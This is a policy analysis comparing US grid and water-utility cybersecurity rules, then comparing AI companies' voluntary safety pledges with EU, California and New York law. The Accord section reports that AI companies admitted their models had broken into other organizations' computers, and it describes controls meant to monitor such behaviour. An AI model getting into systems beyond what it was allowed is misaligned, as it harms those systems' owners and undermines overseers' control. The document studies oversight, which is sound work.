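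Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The case shaped policy for years but may have been an accident, so anyone counting water attacks has to decide whether to include it. Either way, investigators found real weaknesses at Oldsmar, including a single password that its computers shared for remote access.

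These attacks required a similar level of skill to the July attacks. In Aliquippa and Muleshoe, the hackers used equipment open to the internet, and workers regained control by switching to manual operation. None of the attacks is known to have made anyone ill.

### Cyberattacks on American power companies

Hackers have caused blackouts abroad. In December 2015, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Before 2026, no cyberattack was publicly known to have cut power to customers in the United States.

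The closest American case happened on March 5, 2019, when someone used a known flaw to repeatedly restart firewalls at a company that ran wind and solar plants in several western states. The restarts went on for about ten hours, and each one cut the control center's connection to some of the plants for up to five minutes. The plants kept generating, and no customer lost power.

NERC described the incident that September without naming the company, which E&E News later identified as sPower, based in Salt Lake City. The manufacturer had already released a patch for the flaw, but sPower hadn't installed it. The CIP standards didn't require sPower to check for patches every 35 days, because its control center was rated low impact. The attacker may not have known that the firewalls belonged to a power company.

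The intrusion at Littleton, Massachusetts, was less visible and probably more dangerous. Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of the town's electric and water utility in 2023, gathering information that would help in a later attack. The utility found out when the FBI called shortly before Thanksgiving.

Volt Typhoon had victims other than Littleton. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had entered the office networks of energy, water, communications and transportation organizations, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies did not name the energy companies, so the public can't tell how many were subject to binding security rules. The internal monitoring that CIP-015 will require from 2028 is meant to catch this kind of intruder.

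### Gunfire at substations

On April 16, 2013, gunmen fired more than 100 rifle rounds at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. They first cut nearby telephone cables, then shot at the transformers' cooling systems, causing the transformers to leak oil and overheat. The attack disabled 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout.

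FERC reacted unusually fast once the Metcalf attack became national news. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. The internal monitoring standard took more than three times as long. The Metcalf attack had visibly damaged a specific kind of target, and the new standard covered only the small number of substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid.

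On December 3, 2022, someone shot at two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for four days. This was nearly the reverse of Metcalf, because many customers lost power but the bulk grid was never at risk. The physical security standard therefore did not require Duke to protect those sites. FERC ordered NERC to study whether the standard should cover more substations, and NERC recommended against widening its criteria.

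The outage was severe for people in Moore County, but the standard had worked as its drafters intended, because it protects the interconnected grid. A rule meant to protect each community's supply would have to cover thousands more substations. The rifle attack cut power to more customers than any cyberattack on the American grid had by then.

### Poland and Britain

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people. They got into the farms' networks through firewalls that accepted remote logins without a second factor. They then damaged the controllers that link each farm to the local distribution company, in some cases after logging in with default passwords. The farms kept producing power, but the distribution companies could no longer see or control them. At the heating plant, security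 software blocked the hackers' program for wiping its computers.

Investigators also disagreed about who was responsible here, though all the suspected groups were Russian. Poland's national cyber response team linked the attackers to a group that other governments associate with Russia's domestic security service. The security firms ESET and Dragos pointed to Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. According to Newsday, Poland was one of four countries that reported Russian-linked attacks on infrastructure in the months before an April speech by Britain's cybersecurity chief.

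The Telegraph reported on August 22, 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The energy department confirmed the attack but said it involved "a small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider system at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government has not said who was responsible, which plant was hit or how the hackers got in. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks has "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the US water incidents, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

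Poland and Britain both had binding cybersecurity rules for energy companies, but the rules probably didn't cover most of the sites that hackers disrupted. Poland's 2018 law applied to operators the government had designated as essential. A newer European directive covers more companies, but Poland had not yet written it into national law at the time of the attack. In Britain, a government source told the Telegraph that the plant was far below the size at which operators must report cyber incidents. The British rules generally cover generators of at least two gigawatts, and plants like this one, which run for a few hours when demand is high, are far smaller.

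NERC's size threshold leaves the same gap. In the Polish attack, the hackers used much the same method at each of 30 small sites. Phil Tonkin of Dragos said the system could easily do without the British plant, but he saw a danger in how easily attacks of this kind can be repeated at many sites.

The attack on the heating plant in Poland is a better test of defenses at a large site. It failed, but the hackers had already spent months inside the plant's network and stolen information about its operations. An operator might have bought the software that finally stopped them with or without a legal duty, so this one success is little evidence of the law's effect.

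### What the incident reports count

American electric companies have to report disturbances to the Department of Energy on a standard form. Reportable events include cyberattacks and physical attacks that interrupt operations, and outages that affect 50,000 or more customers for at least an hour. The most urgent reports are due within an hour and others within six. The department publishes a yearly list with the date, place and type of each event.

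NERC has a separate system, with a narrower definition. Until 2021 a company had to report a cyber incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task that the grid's reliability depended on. FERC showed how much this mattered in Order 848, which it issued in July 2018. It compared three official counts for 2016:

| Reporting system | Cyber incidents, 2016 |
|---|---|
| NERC's mandatory reports | 0 |
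| Department of Energy disturbance reports | 4 (2 actual, 2 suspected) |
| Incidents in the energy sector that a federal response team handled | 59 |

Intruders could have been in the grid despite the count of zero. The 59 incidents included some at oil and gas companies, and many of the 59 may have involved office computers. Two of the Department of Energy's four were only suspected. Each figure was accurate under its own definition, and someone could have cited any of them as the number of cyberattacks on American energy that year.

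FERC ordered NERC to collect reports of attempts as well as successful attacks, and the wider rule took effect in January 2021. Companies now have an hour to report an incident that affects the grid and until the end of the next day to report an attempt. But each company still decides what counts as an attempt, a common complaint among Sahin's interviewees.

Most incidents on the Department of Energy's list are physical. Companies reported roughly 100 physical attacks, threats and cases of vandalism or suspicious activity in 2021, and passed that total in the first eight months of 2022, before the Moore County shooting. A cut fence and a disabled substation each count as one report. Companies may also have started reporting minor cases they once ignored because the problem was getting more attention.

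The water sector has no national list like this. A utility can report an attack to the FBI, CISA, its state or WaterISAC, or to nobody. Only about 420 of the country's roughly 151,000 water systems belong to WaterISAC, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the July attacks. The Department of Energy's records include the 2019 firewall restarts, although no customer lost power, but hackers could disable a pump at a small water system without any federal record of it. The grid's reporting systems also miss intrusions, such as the one at Littleton, which an FBI investigation uncovered.

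## Whether the rules explain the difference

Hackers disrupted water systems in about a dozen states in the summer of 2026, and nobody has publicly identified a company bound by the CIP standards among the victims. Binding rules could explain the difference. But grid companies tend to be larger and richer than water utilities, they recover their costs differently, and the hackers may not have been looking for them. Any of these could explain the difference even if the rules had no effect.

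### Other explanations

Size is the most obvious alternative explanation, because a large company can spread the cost of a security team over many customers. If size explained the whole difference, big water utilities would be about as secure as big electric companies. The inspector general's scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 9% of water systems serving 50,000 people or more, so size doesn't guarantee security. But nobody has published the same scan of electric companies. It might also have found weaknesses at 9% of them, because the CIP standards don't cover most of the office networks and websites that an outside scan can see.

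Money also affects the age of the equipment. CSIS notes that many operators run old systems that vendors no longer patch. A patching rule can't help there, and replacing the equipment costs far more than changing a password.

Shareholder-owned electric companies can ask their state regulator to add new security equipment to the investments on which they earn a return. Suppose a company with 654,600 customers, the average for its type, buys $10 million of equipment, writes it off over ten years and earns 9% on it. In the first year customers pay $1 million for the equipment and $900,000 for the return, a total of about $2.90 per customer. If the company can raise money at less than 9%, its shareholders gain from the purchase. A city water department has no shareholders, and to buy the same equipment it has to persuade the council to raise water bills.

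The rules may have helped electric companies get this money, since a state regulator would find it hard to refuse a cost that federal law requires. Cost recovery is therefore partly a separate explanation and partly one of the ways the rules work. The same is true of staff expertise, because some of the grid's experts learned their skills by writing the standards and complying with them. Rural water utilities have had no similar way to build expertise, and according to ICIT, a think tank on infrastructure security, budget pressure at CISA and EPA has reduced the hands-on help they used to get.

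The attackers' choice of targets is harder to assess. Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech has found many programmable logic controllers, which run both power grids and water plants, exposed to the internet. If the July hackers searched for two controller models and attacked whatever they found, a lack of grid victims would mean that grid companies had left fewer of those devices online, which is what the rules are for. If they picked water systems because tampering with tap water frightens people, the grid would have escaped regardless of its defenses.

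Differences in detection could skew the comparison either way, since grid companies probably notice more intrusions but water utilities find disruptions harder to hide. *OT Cyber Policy* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, finds that federal officials lack a full picture of the country's critical operational technology and of how one failure could cause others. Without that picture, nobody can rank the sectors by direct measurement.

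### What officials and managers credit

The federal government has mainly approached infrastructure security through "partnerships" with private owners in each sector, with varying amounts of regulation. Atkins and Lawson (2021) interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers for *An Improvised Patchwork* to learn why some partnerships worked better than others. The best predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to the companies' own operations and the regulatory pressure on them.

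A company that loses income when its computers fail already has a reason to cooperate, and regulation gives one to companies that otherwise lack it. Large grid companies have both reasons, so their record can't show how much each contributed. Small water systems have faced little regulatory pressure, and until recently few had experienced an attack that stopped their pumps.

Atkins and Lawson also attribute part of the difference to the government agency in charge of each sector. Agencies do better when they have a long relationship with the industry, know cybersecurity and have resources to help companies. Trust matters in every sector, and it often begins with personal relationships. An official could get to know the security chiefs of the 400 or so companies that have to meet most CIP requirements, but not the managers of 49,500 community water systems. The agencies' resources differ too.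 TSA once had a single employee for pipeline security, and EPA had no incident reporting system of its own. Giving EPA the power to write standards would not by itself remove these differences.

Finance has the best reputation of any sector for this kind of cooperation, but Atkins and Lawson's *Cooperation amidst competition* (2021) concludes that "considerable gaps remain" even there. Banks are also closely regulated and lose money directly when hackers get in, so their relative success is poor evidence that partnership alone works. Atkins and Lawson's *Integration of Effort* (2021) calls the current strategy flawed and recommends much closer joint work with a relatively small number of systemically important firms. That might suit banks and big grid operators, but it would leave out towns like Braham.

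These findings rest on the judgment of people who took part in the partnerships. An official who spent years building relationships with an industry may overrate their value, and the 40 interviews covered several sectors, with only a handful in each. The interviews are still useful because people on both sides, including managers who worked under regulation, described what led companies to act.

### How many grid victims to expect

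The lack of known grid victims is only informative if we would otherwise have expected some. Minnesota's information technology agency said that hackers had targeted more than 30 community water systems, as Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reported. The country has about 153,000 public water systems and 1,492 registered entities. If registered entities were exactly as exposed as water systems, then:

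expected grid victims = water victims ÷ water systems × registered entities

30 ÷ 153,000 × 1,492 = 0.3

The rate among water systems is 0.02%. At that rate, 0.3 victims would be expected on the register, and the chance of seeing none would be about 75%. Zero would therefore be the most likely result even if the standards had no effect. If new solar and wind owners have brought the register to 1,700, the expected number is still only about 0.3.

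That calculation divides one state's victims by the whole country's water systems, which makes the rate too low. Shea (2026), in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, reported victims in six other states by August 3. Many of the 153,000 systems also have no controller to attack. Minnesota itself has a little under 1,000 community water systems, so 30 victims there is about 3%. The answer depends heavily on which figures go into the formula:

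| Water victims | Water systems | Rate | Expected grid victims | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in Minnesota | 153,000 public systems nationwide | 0.02% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 30 in Minnesota | 49,500 community systems nationwide | 0.06% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 100 nationwide, from CISA's July count | 49,500 community systems nationwide | 0.2% | 3 | 5% |
| 30 in Minnesota | About 1,000 community systems in Minnesota | 3% | 45 | Almost zero |

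The last row would make the grid's record look remarkable, but it is valid only if the hackers targeted every state as heavily as Minnesota. It is better to apply the Minnesota rate to Minnesota alone, where we would expect 1.2 victims if 40 registered entities ran equipment there, with a 30% chance of none. The CISA row is probably the fairest national estimate, though it is based on a count of exposed systems rather than utilities.

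The percentages also assume that each company's chance of being hacked is independent of the others'. Some of the July victims were hit in groups, because contractors had set up several of their networks in similar ways. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that the hackers would find a contractor serving 30 grid companies. The expected number of victims would be three, as in the CISA row, but the chance of none would be 90% instead of 5%. On the other hand, the formula may set the expected number too low, because a large power company may own hundreds of controllers and an intruder could get in through any of them.

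Given these estimates, the absence of known victims among grid companies is mild evidence that they were less exposed. That evidence would be weaker if one of the unnamed energy companies in the April advisory turned out to be a registered entity.

### Comparisons within a sector

Comparing companies within one sector removes some differences in size, money and equipment. The first such comparison is the grid before and after 2008. FERC interviewed utilities that year, after the voluntary Aurora advisory, and judged 28 of 30 still vulnerable. In 2025 its auditors found that most procedures met binding requirements. But the interviews concerned one weakness, while the audits covered procedures for dozens of tasks. Companies with no such rules probably also improved over those 17 years, as chemical companies outside Responsible Care did.

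A better test would subtract the improvement that happened without rules. With invented figures for the share of sites that have replaced their factory passwords, it would look like this:

| | Before 2008 | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk grid, with binding rules | 40% | 95% | 55 points |
| Local distribution, without them | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

In this example, the rules would account for 25 of the 55 points. That might be an underestimate, since many companies run both kinds of equipment and staff who learn good habits on one will use them on the other. Nobody has published real figures of this kind.

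The evidence is limited to a few incidents. Volt Typhoon got into a local distributor in Littleton, and the unpatched firewalls at sPower belonged to a control center with a low impact rating. The standards required little or nothing at either site, which fits the idea that the rules matter. But these are only the cases that became public, and intruders who got into a well-protected control center might be better at staying hidden.

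NERC's regional bodies could run a more precise test with companies they already oversee. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines has a low impact rating, while one with five has a medium rating. The same company may own both and send the same engineers to each. If it had changed passwords only at its five-line substations, money and expertise would not explain the difference.

In the water sector, the 3,300-person threshold allows a rough comparison. Braham was below it and Plymouth far above it, yet hackers took over control devices in both. Two cities prove little, but the result is unsurprising. The law required Plymouth only to produce documents, and EPA's inspections suggest that such documents are often poor.

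Some towns own both their water system and their electric utility, so one council sets both budgets. Where the electric utility must follow CIP standards, comparing the two would hold many other factors constant. But most town electric utilities only distribute power, so there may be few suitable cases.

The 2021 change stopped pipeline operators from avoiding scrutiny by naming no critical facilities, as many had done before. It is unknown whether the pipelines are also harder to break into, because there is no baseline for comparison.

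### The case for voluntary and targeted measures

The strongest argument against extending grid-style rules to everyone concerns wasted effort. Suppose 2% of community water systems, about 990, have a controller open to the internet, and that fixing each one costs $5,000. An agency could scan for the devices, call the owners and pay for every repair for about $5 million. A rule that made all 49,500 systems spend $5,000 a year on assessments and records would cost nearly $250 million a year, mostly at systems without the problem. Anne Hobson of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, defends targeted, sector-specific solutions in her debate with Richard Forno, *Should the Government Require Companies to Meet Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Infrastructure?*

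Voluntary measures can also work faster and encourage candor. Utilities can act on a warning the same day, whereas the grid's internal monitoring rule will take more than five years to apply to the first companies. Managers may speak more freely to officials who can't fine them, and some of Sahin's interviewees said that distrust of the agencies kept utilities from reporting.

*Some Reasons Why Cyber Regulation Doesn't Work* (2021), by the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association, cites research in which health care and finance, both heavily regulated, scored no better on security than less regulated fields such as information technology and professional services. The federal government, which has binding rules of its own, also scored poorly.

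That comparison has the same weakness as the one between the grid and water utilities. Governments regulate hospitals and banks partly because attackers want what they hold, and hospitals have to keep old machines running around the clock. A regulated sector could score the same as law firms and still be far more secure than it would have been without rules.

The targeted program would work only if the agency could find the exposed devices and the owners acted when it called. Scans tend to miss controllers behind cellular modems, and many utilities evidently didn't act on the April warning. Repairs would also have to continue every year, because contractors keep installing modems. The program is still a good one, and a short rule against exposed controllers would make it stronger, because officials could then insist on repairs when they call.

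Another reply is that others bear most of the cost when a utility fails. Say an attack on a water department has a 5% chance of happening each year, and would cost the department $20,000 in overtime and repairs and the town's residents and businesses another $500,000. The department's expected loss is $1,000 a year, and the residents' and businesses' is $25,000. A protection that stops the attack for $10,000 a year is worth buying for the town as a whole, but the department would spend more on it than it saves. A paper from the Mercatus Center quotes a 2008 CSIS commission as representative of this view: "market forces alone will never provide the level of security necessary."

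Market pressure is also weakest where security is poorest. Water customers can't switch suppliers, and most Americans get their water from a local government, which has no shareholders. Joel Brenner, who reported on MIT workshops about infrastructure security, complained that most standards were advisory and recommended changing companies' economic, tax and liability incentives. Liability might work for a private pipeline, but if a town sued its own water department, the damages would come from the same residents they were meant to compensate.

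Some evidence suggests that large electric companies rank cyber risk lower than governments do. Sheehan, writing for a London School of Economics blog, counted words in the risk sections of big electric companies' 2021 annual filings. "Cyber" ranked 178th of nearly 5,400 terms, with about 100 mentions, and "ransomware" appeared four times. She concludes that only vigorous regulation will make the companies share the government's priorities. But these companies had been under binding rules for 13 years, so the filings could equally be evidence that rules don't change priorities. Word counts are also a crude measure, because words like "operations" and "costs" appear in discussions of any risk, including hacking. Sheehan also gives the Tennessee Valley Authority as an example of a private company, but the federal government owns it.

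Partnerships also tend to weaken with time. According to a CSIS report, a sense of urgency holds them together, and their success depends on how participants see the costs and benefits. If so, voluntary effort would be strongest just after an attack, and a utility that had never been attacked would have the least reason to join.

The grid's rules are a compromise between the two camps. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) describes NERC as a self-regulatory organization and a crucial example of industry-led governance. The grid's record therefore supports rules that an industry drafts and a government agency backs with penalties. It is much weaker evidence for rules that an agency writes alone, as EPA would for water under S. 5368.

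### How strong each conclusion is

The best-supported conclusion is that binding rules with outside checks get companies to adopt protections they would otherwise skip. Very few utilities fixed the Aurora weakness when doing so was optional. EPA's inspectors found default passwords at water systems that had no duty to change them, while NERC's enforcers can make a company replace a default password at a medium-impact site. The managers and officials Atkins and Lawson interviewed also cited regulatory pressure. Size and money probably explain a substantial part of the gap between the sectors, but nobody can say how much. The conclusion is also much weaker for rules that require a plan than for rules that require a specific protection.

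The claim that the rules have prevented disruptions is plausible but less certain. The July hackers needed a controller they could reach from the internet, so a company that obeyed a rule against exposed controllers would have stopped them. This reasoning is better evidence than the incident counts, because a count of zero means little. The grid also has advantages unrelated to computer security rules. Operators can route power around a lost substation, as they did after the Metcalf shooting, so some successful attacks on bulk equipment would cause no outage.

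There is almost no evidence on whether the rules help against patient state-backed intruders. Iran may have been behind the July attacks, but the hackers' methods were simple. Volt Typhoon is more patient, but the public doesn't know whether its long-term victims included registered entities. If utilities report more intrusions once CIP-015's internal monitoring begins in 2028, the most likely reason will be that they have begun to find intruders who were already in their networks.

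## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what the law now requires

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers before releasing them. No law required the tests, and no agency checked whether the companies ran them. Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some of these promises mandatory. The table compares the promises and the laws on the same four points as the utility rules.

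| | Coverage | Content | Outside checking | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Eight promises, including testing and protection against theft | None | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and don't release models that exceed its limits | None required | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, board oversight | An auditor that the company hires | Bad publicity |
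| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful | Documentation; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
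| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office, but no required audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All 16 promised to have people attack their models to look for dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The other promises were to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on each model, research social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

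The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September promises applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best model, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best without breaking them.

The White House set up no way to monitor the results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

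The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores they list for individual companies. The companies did best on labeling AI-made content, averaging 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

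These scores measure what companies published. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and a company could earn a point for a policy it ignored. Like utilities, AI companies have a reason to keep some security details secret. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security, so it was possible to disclose some information safely.

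The study also can't show whether the promises changed how the companies behaved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the promises. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within about six months of making a promise, what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

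### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024 companies at the AI summit in Seoul made more specific promises, which 20 companies eventually signed. Each would set thresholds for risks it considered intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It would not develop or release a model if it could not bring the risk below its threshold. It would also publish these rules in a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

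The promise to publish a framework is one of the few AI promises with a clear compliance rate, because it is easy to check whether a company has published a document. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in July 2026, more than two years after the summit.

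The published frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

A standard from nuclear power may be harsh for AI companies, which are new to this kind of planning. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the 12 for each criterion. The gap was largest in governance, which includes who can stop a release and whether anyone independent checks the decision. Seven of the 12 companies got zero for involving internal auditors, though appointing one requires no new science.

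Most frameworks also use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Suppose one company writes that it will hire outside testers before every release, and another writes that it may consider doing so where appropriate. If both skip the testing, only the first has broken a promise, so the company with the weaker policy has the better compliance record.

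Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. Few outsiders can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardized outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous was the most demanding part of the Seoul text, because a company that kept it could lose its place in the market. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by an advocacy group, found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their danger limits. Its reviewers object in particular to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and recommend that the company restore its earlier commitment.

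Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A reasonable argument for this is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most powerful models, and the public may be no safer. But if every company waits for the others, none will pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Neither proposal defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

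None of the four companies broke a law by changing its pledge. Pipeline operators were equally free to drop TSA's voluntary guidelines before 2021. TSA did not know what the operators were doing, but outsiders could compare the AI companies' old and new pledges line by line because the documents were public.

The index also grades nine companies overall. Seven outside reviewers considered 37 indicators, with evidence up to June 3, 2026:

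| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The grades are easier to dispute than the finding about pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the method penalizes developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Still, the institute, SaferAI, and Wang and colleagues used different methods and ranked the companies in mostly the same order, and all three placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top.

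### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The signing followed several admissions by AI companies that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. The text is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

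- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it gets into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

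Meta, which is bound by the Accord, helped write it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also drafted it. Utilities draft the grid's security standards too, but FERC can reject a draft or order changes.

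Coverage is narrower than in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft is developing its own models. No Chinese or European company signed.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

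| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

These dates are easy to check, which is an improvement on the 2023 promises. But the companies only have to hire auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies need to have any minimum standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could confirm that a company meets its own standard without judging whether the standard is any good.

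Trump called the Accord "morally binding." Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework," according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, though he added that companies can't ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to codify its steps in law over time. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

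### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of each model's training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for models that anyone can download. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

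The Act describes these duties broadly, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories have to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so a regulator now receives documents that companies used to write only for themselves and the public. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

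The code also makes it harder for outsiders to judge companies. A developer can give its framework to the AI Office without publishing the whole text, so a company with no public framework may still be complying with the code.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

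### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. If they significantly change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' criticism that companies had weakened their frameworks without explanation.

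California holds each company to the framework it writes but doesn't approve the framework, whereas TSA has to approve a pipeline operator's security plan. California's approach turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can now be fined for breaking a firm commitment to outside testing, but not for skipping testing it only said it may consider. The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company sets its thresholds and protects its weights.

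Stelling and colleagues noted in December 2025 that it was unclear what would count as violating a framework. This uncertainty was at issue in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, so the accusation is not an enforcement action.

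New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it after enactment to follow California's law closely, but companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee the companies.

The maximum penalties differ greatly. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue:

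- EU: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million, or 11 days of revenue
- California: $1 million for one violation, or 26 minutes of revenue

Duke Energy's $10 million grid settlement was a larger share of its revenue than a single Californian fine would be for a developer of this size, although a developer could be fined for several violations. The maximum European fine is large enough to affect any company's decisions, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

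The three laws are too new to have an enforcement record like NERC's. California's is less than a year old, the Commission's power to fine is four months old, and New York's law has not taken effect.

### Federal orders and bills

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, but the federal government has used older powers to stop a release. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department cited national security and used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to "trusted partners" at first, because the government wanted time to assess it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) dates GPT-5.6's public launch to July 9. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable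 5 as well.

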